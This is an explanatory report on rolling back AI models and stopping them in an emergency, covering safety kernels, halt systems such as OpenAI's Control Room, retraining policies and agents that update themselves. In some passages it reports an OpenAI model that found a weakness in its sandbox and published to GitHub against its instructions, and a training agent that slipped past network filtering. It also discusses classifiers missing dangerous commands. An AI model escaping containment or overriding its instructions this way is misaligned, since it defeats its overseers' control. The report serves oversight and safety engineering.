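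The classifier missed 116 of the dangerous commands, and the human reviewers caught only six of those, so adding their review to the classifier would have helped very little. A second language model could also miss many of the same cases, since models tend to make the same errors.

Giving a classifier a strict instruction does not make it a safety kernel. Anthropic has since told its classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, but the classifier can refuse only the actions it recognizes, and in the earlier tests it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial examples. A firewall that blocks every address outside a short list has no comparable error rate, though it also blocks harmless connections and does not stop leaks to addresses on the list.

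A company can use both a classifier and a kernel to check the same action. In the payment example, a classifier could read each invoice and flag a charge for goods that nobody ordered, which the kernel would let through. If the classifier missed a series of false invoices, the kernel would still limit the loss to $10,000 a day. For changes to important live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions.

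## Rollback and emergency stops

A payment limit caps the damage a faulty agent can do, but the agent will keep making the same mistake until someone replaces it or turns it off. Engineers can roll the service back to an earlier version before they understand the fault, which is a great advantage when nobody can fully explain the component.

### Rollback and its alternatives

Suppose an airline updates its chat assistant, and the new version starts telling passengers that nonrefundable tickets are refundable. The airline can roll back to the previous version, but it loses the update's other improvements. A corrective release, such as the new version with an added instruction about refunds, would keep those improvements, but it takes time to write and may introduce a new fault. The airline could also switch off one feature by sending all refund questions to its staff, or halt the assistant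 entirely.

Teams often combine a rollback with a corrective release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's system prompt to reduce the model's flattery, then restored the earlier version. A rollback usually makes sense when the fault is serious or unexplained, but a corrective release is better when the old version has a worse fault, such as a security hole that the update closed.

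Most rollbacks of ordinary software are uneventful, including those at companies that serve language models. OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025) describes a faulty code change to a system that mainly managed low-priority work but also ran some live models. Engineers rolled back the change, and the disruption lasted about 20 minutes for one model and 35 minutes for ChatGPT's search.

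### How much harm happens before a rollback

The number of bad answers that users receive before a rollback takes effect is

requests per second × share of traffic × failure rate × (time to detect + time to revert)

The table applies this formula to a hypothetical service that receives 1,000 requests per second and takes ten minutes to revert.

| Fault | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Time to detect | Bad answers | Bad answers during the revert |
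|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 5% | 20% | 2 minutes | 7,200 | 6,000 |
| Wrong advice | 5% | 0.1% | 3 days | 12,990 | 30 |
| Wrong advice | 100% | 0.1% | 3 days | 259,800 | 600 |

With the crash, most of the harm occurs while engineers are reverting, so a faster rollback would help a lot. With the wrong advice, an instant rollback would prevent only 600 of the 259,800 bad answers, while detecting the fault in half the time would prevent about 130,000. The worst faults of language models often produce no error message, so a provider will usually gain more from better detection or a longer period at 5% of traffic than from a faster rollback.

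Rolling back a deployment can take longer than detecting a fault if the fault disables the tools engineers need for the rollback. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* describes a monitoring service that, four minutes after it was deployed, overwhelmed the software managing most of OpenAI's large clusters. Engineers identified the cause within minutes, but removing the service required the software it had overwhelmed.

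The formula counts failures, not their severity. It also assumes that the harm ends when the old version returns.

### What has to be true for a rollback to work

A rollback ends the harm from a new version if the old version still exists and is acceptable, the data and systems around it haven't changed in ways it can't handle, and people can undo or tolerate what the new version has already done.

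Rolling back ordinary software can fail when the old version cannot read data written by the new one. Suppose a new version of a customer database stores telephone numbers with country codes, and the old version rejects any number that begins with a plus sign. If the company rolled back after a week, it would be unable to read the numbers of its newest customers. Engineers can avoid this by releasing a version that reads both formats before releasing one that writes the new format.

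A language model's weights and system prompt are files, so a provider that has kept them can restore them exactly. To reproduce earlier behavior exactly, it may also have to restore the serving stack. Some companies keep old versions ready to run. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Cisco does this for models that detect attacks on other language models. Retraining such a model can make it block requests it used to allow, which disrupts customers' work. Cisco therefore deploys several unchangeable versions side by side, tests new ones on copied traffic, and can return to the exact version it used before.

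Stored memories are harder to restore. Suppose a flattering model saves a note that a user's plan to quit their job and open a restaurant is well researched. After the rollback, the earlier model reads this note as background and may give worse advice because of it. The operator could delete every note written while the bad version was in service, but this would also delete notes about the user's new address and allergy. Labeling each note with the version that wrote it would at least let the operator find the suspect ones and have a model or a person review them.

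### The return of GPT-4o and the retirement of models

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users objected, some because they missed the older model's warmth and others because they had built their workflows around it. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers.

This was only a partial rollback, since GPT-5 stayed in service. OpenAI could bring the old model back quickly because it still had the weights and the capacity to run them. The episode also shows that providers and users may disagree about which version is acceptable. OpenAI considered GPT-5 the better model, and it may well have been better on average, but that didn't much help someone whose prompts no longer worked. A provider also can't restore people's habits. Users who spend months with a new version adapt to it, so a rollback disrupts them again.

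The old version doesn't stay available forever. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again in February 2026. Businesses can often request a fixed version by name, but providers eventually retire these versions too. Anthropic has promised customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model. In November 2025 it also committed to keeping the weights of its public models for as long as the company exists. A retired model could therefore return later, but a deployer can't roll back to a model that the provider stores but no longer serves.

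A deployer can therefore roll back only for a limited time. If it spends 20 of the 60 days testing a replacement and ten on a canary release, it can still go back for 30 days after the full switch. If it waits until the last week, it has almost no time to go back. Even 30 days is too short to catch a harm that takes two months to appear. After the retirement date, the only fallback is a different model, which the deployer should have tested with its own prompts beforehand. A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights can keep the old version indefinitely.

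An old version can also become unacceptable while it sits in storage. For example, attackers may have published a way around its safeguards, or a tool it uses may have changed its request format.

### Actions that a rollback leaves in place

When the new version is an agent, a rollback doesn't reverse the payments it made, the emails it sent or the files it deleted. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which the operator withdrew an agent's publication too late. An internal model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It was told to post results only on the company's Slack, but the contest rules called for posting them on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, then submitted its method to the public project.

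OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already read it. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, a competitor's model. The leaked training technique did little harm, but closing the page would have been equally ineffective if the model had published customers' medical records.

Operators can make some actions reversible by delaying them. Suppose an agent writes 100 emails an hour, someone notices a fault after three hours, and stopping the agent takes another five minutes. Without a delay, it sends 308 bad emails. If each email waits in an outbox for a time D, and the operator empties the outbox when stopping the agent, the number that get out is

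100 × (time to detect + time to stop − D)

or zero if D is longer than the other two times combined. A one-hour delay reduces the number to 208, and a four-hour delay reduces it to zero. The delay has to exceed the time it takes to notice the fault, so it works well for invoices, which can wait a day, and badly for a chat with a customer.

### OpenAI's pause and its halt system

On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI used a gap in network filtering to send a question to an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

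OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated the cause. It added blocks in two independent layers of the network, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). This was the company's second pause of the year. The first, a two-week pause announced in August, was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns, Fortune (2026) reported. The company had determined that an unreleased model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its own policy required a pause at that level. Setting such a trigger in advance helps because a company has strong commercial reasons to continue once a training run is under way.

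OpenAI now has a central system, *Control Room*, for stopping models in its research infrastructure. The company promises that model output will halt within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Control Room acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. These servers check whether a job still has permission to run but store the answer briefly, and 日本時事新聞 attributes the 35 seconds to this storage. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, model output also stops.

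If OpenAI had used such a system on September 20 as soon as the person acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended after less than 19 minutes instead of 168. Removing the remaining 35 seconds would have shortened it by only about 3%. Someone still has to decide to stop the job, which could easily take longer than the halt.

A large group of agents can take many actions in the 35 seconds before a halt is complete. OpenAI has used 10,000 agents together on a single mathematical problem. Assuming each agent takes one action every five seconds, a group that size would take 70,000 actions in 35 seconds and 18 million in two and a half hours. A single agent would take seven in 35 seconds. If one action in 10,000 were irreversible, the group would take seven irreversible actions in 35 seconds and 1,800 in two and a half hours.

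Halting a model's output also doesn't stop programs the model has already started, and the deployer has to stop any that run outside the provider's own systems. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for customers, explains that the company can block further steps only in conversations that use certain features, such as stored reasoning. For other requests through the same interface, OpenAI can send an alert but doesn't stop the conversation automatically, and an older interface isn't covered at all. When OpenAI does block a request, the guide says the customer's program should stop sending out actions and should not automatically retry the blocked task. A program that treats the block as a network error and tries again would defeat the purpose of the block.

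### Reviews before each wider use

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to the public. 日本時事新聞 reports that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to a wider stage. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring. Staff use the model outside that isolation, where it can reach the internet, the company's Slack and its source code, so OpenAI first tests its behavior, partly by replaying past coding sessions. Before a public release, it adds further evaluations and, for its most capable models, tests by outsiders.

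These reviews matter for rollback because a rollback can undo less after each move. OpenAI can delete an isolated training environment and start again. But once staff have used a model for a month, code it wrote may be part of the company's systems, and withdrawing the model leaves that code in place.

OpenAI used this kind of halt on the long-running model that posted to GitHub. It paused staff access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews a whole session instead of single actions. It then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be low severity. After restoring limited access, it saw no serious circumvention for several weeks. But the replay was a favorable test, because OpenAI had designed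 the safeguards in response to those same incidents. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier misbehavior in the replay.

A company also needs a standard for resuming work after a stop. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The goal is a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI acknowledges that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI.

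### Choosing between retraining, alerting and reverting

When a model's results get worse, the cause may be the model, the data or a change in the world. Suppose a bank's fraud detector suddenly misses more fraud. The bank should retrain it if criminals have changed their methods, but if a broken data feed is reporting every amount in cents instead of dollars, retraining would fit the detector to incorrect amounts.

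Sadeghian and colleagues turned this distinction into a rule that permits retraining only if a detector has signaled a change, enough correct answers have arrived, and the current model's measured performance has fallen. If there are signs of change but a condition is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model. A retrained model must pass a two-stage canary, and the system reverts if it fails. After a rollback caused by corrupted data, retraining is blocked until the data recover or a time limit expires. After a rollback caused by a poor new model, retraining is blocked except in an emergency.

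Each policy's score was its number of correct predictions minus penalties for its actions. By default, the penalty for a rollback was a fifth of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for an alert was a twentieth. If the penalty for retraining equals 200 wrong predictions, a rollback's is 40 and an alert's is ten. Retraining that raises accuracy by two percentage points then makes up for its penalty after 10,000 predictions.

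The rule was not the best policy overall. Frequent retraining worked best when its cost was low. On four of the 13 data streams, the rule beat retraining at every signal, retraining on a schedule, and doing nothing, but only within a limited range of higher costs. The retraining policies beat it even on the stream that the researchers had chosen to test recovery from corrupted data.

For language models, the most useful part is separating the causes. A deployer whose invoice reader gets worse should find out whether the provider changed the model, suppliers changed their invoices or a scanner is producing blurred images, because a rollback helps only in the first case. The rule itself transfers less well because it depends on correct answers eventually becoming available. For lease summaries they may never become available, and in that case the rule would never allow the system to retrain,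 only to keep alerting people.

### Changes that agents make to themselves

Some agents rewrite their own prompts, memories and tool settings as they learn from past work. This can change their behavior without changing their weights, so a provider can't undo the change by restoring the old weights. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a procedure for deciding which of these updates to keep.

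The agent may propose any change, but it doesn't control the test. An auditor freezes the proposed version and compares it with the current one on fresh tasks. The proposed version must improve on at least one chosen goal by a set margin, and no protected ability may fall more than a set amount below a fixed reference version. It must also meet strict requirements, such as limits on tool permissions, however much it improves elsewhere. If it passes all these checks, it goes to a small canary deployment.

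Comparing each update with a fixed reference prevents a gradual decline. If each update could be one point worse than the version before it, 20 updates could add up to a 20-point loss, whereas allowing each to be at most one point worse than the same reference keeps the total loss within one point. When operators need a new reference, Lonkar has them test it directly against the old one so that they know how much could be lost across several references.

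Lonkar also requires the auditor to compare the automatic grader with a more trusted procedure, using a separate sample for each proposed version. The check is needed because an update might raise the grader's scores by changing only the style of the answers, much as GPT-4o's flattery pleased its raters.

These tests need a lot of data. Lonkar uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any bounded scores. With scores from 0 to 1 and a 5% chance of error, estimating one difference to within three points takes

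n = 2 × ln(20) / 0.03² ≈ 6,700

tasks. The earlier paired comparison needed only 870 because it assumed that the versions disagreed on just a tenth of the tasks. Each new proposal needs its own fresh sample, and the allowed error has to be divided among all the proposals and measures, so the true number is higher still. An agent that proposes a change every day would exhaust most companies' supply of graded tasks.

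Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation but not on a real agent.

### When stopping is dangerous

A stop can do harm if it interrupts a task. Suppose an agent is moving patient records to a new system by copying each one, checking the copy and deleting the original. Stopping it between records is harmless. But if it works in batches and has told the clinic to start using the new system, a stop may leave doctors with half the records. A database can cancel an unfinished transaction and restore the earlier state, but no such mechanism covers a job that spans a database, an email account and a bank. Operators can reduce the risk by having the agent record each completed step, so that a person or another agent can finish the job or reverse it.

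Restarting can be dangerous too. OpenAI describes an incident in which a protective mechanism had paused some of the operations that assign computing capacity to models. Other automated systems kept queuing changes based on information that was going out of date. When the pause ended, all the changes ran at once and took many model servers out of service, which disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. Discarding the queue or releasing it gradually would have been safer.

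An industrial process in a factory or power station may not be safe to stop suddenly. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an agent that decides whether to reboot a live industrial process after a possible intrusion, using only six counts of network traffic. An unnecessary reboot could do more damage than a minor intrusion. When a process can't simply be stopped, it is safer to hand it to a simple, trusted controller, as the Simplex architecture does.

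Whether to stop depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. Let q be that probability, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and C the cost of stopping for no reason. Stopping is worthwhile if

q × H > (1 − q) × C

If only 2% of alarms are real, stopping at every alarm is worthwhile only if a necessary stop prevents more than 49 times the harm that a needless one causes. A research job easily meets this condition when a stop could prevent a leak of private data and a needless one delays work by an hour. An agent that routes ambulances may not meet it, even when the fault is fairly serious.

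An operator can lower C by stopping only part of the system. Anthony (2026) reports in *ServiceNow says AI agent kill switches need business context* that the software company ServiceNow favors a graduated response that depends on the risk, the agent's permissions and the business process it supports. For example, an operator could take away an ambulance agent's power to send vehicles but let it keep suggesting routes to a human dispatcher. This works only if enough dispatchers on duty can still do the job without the agent.
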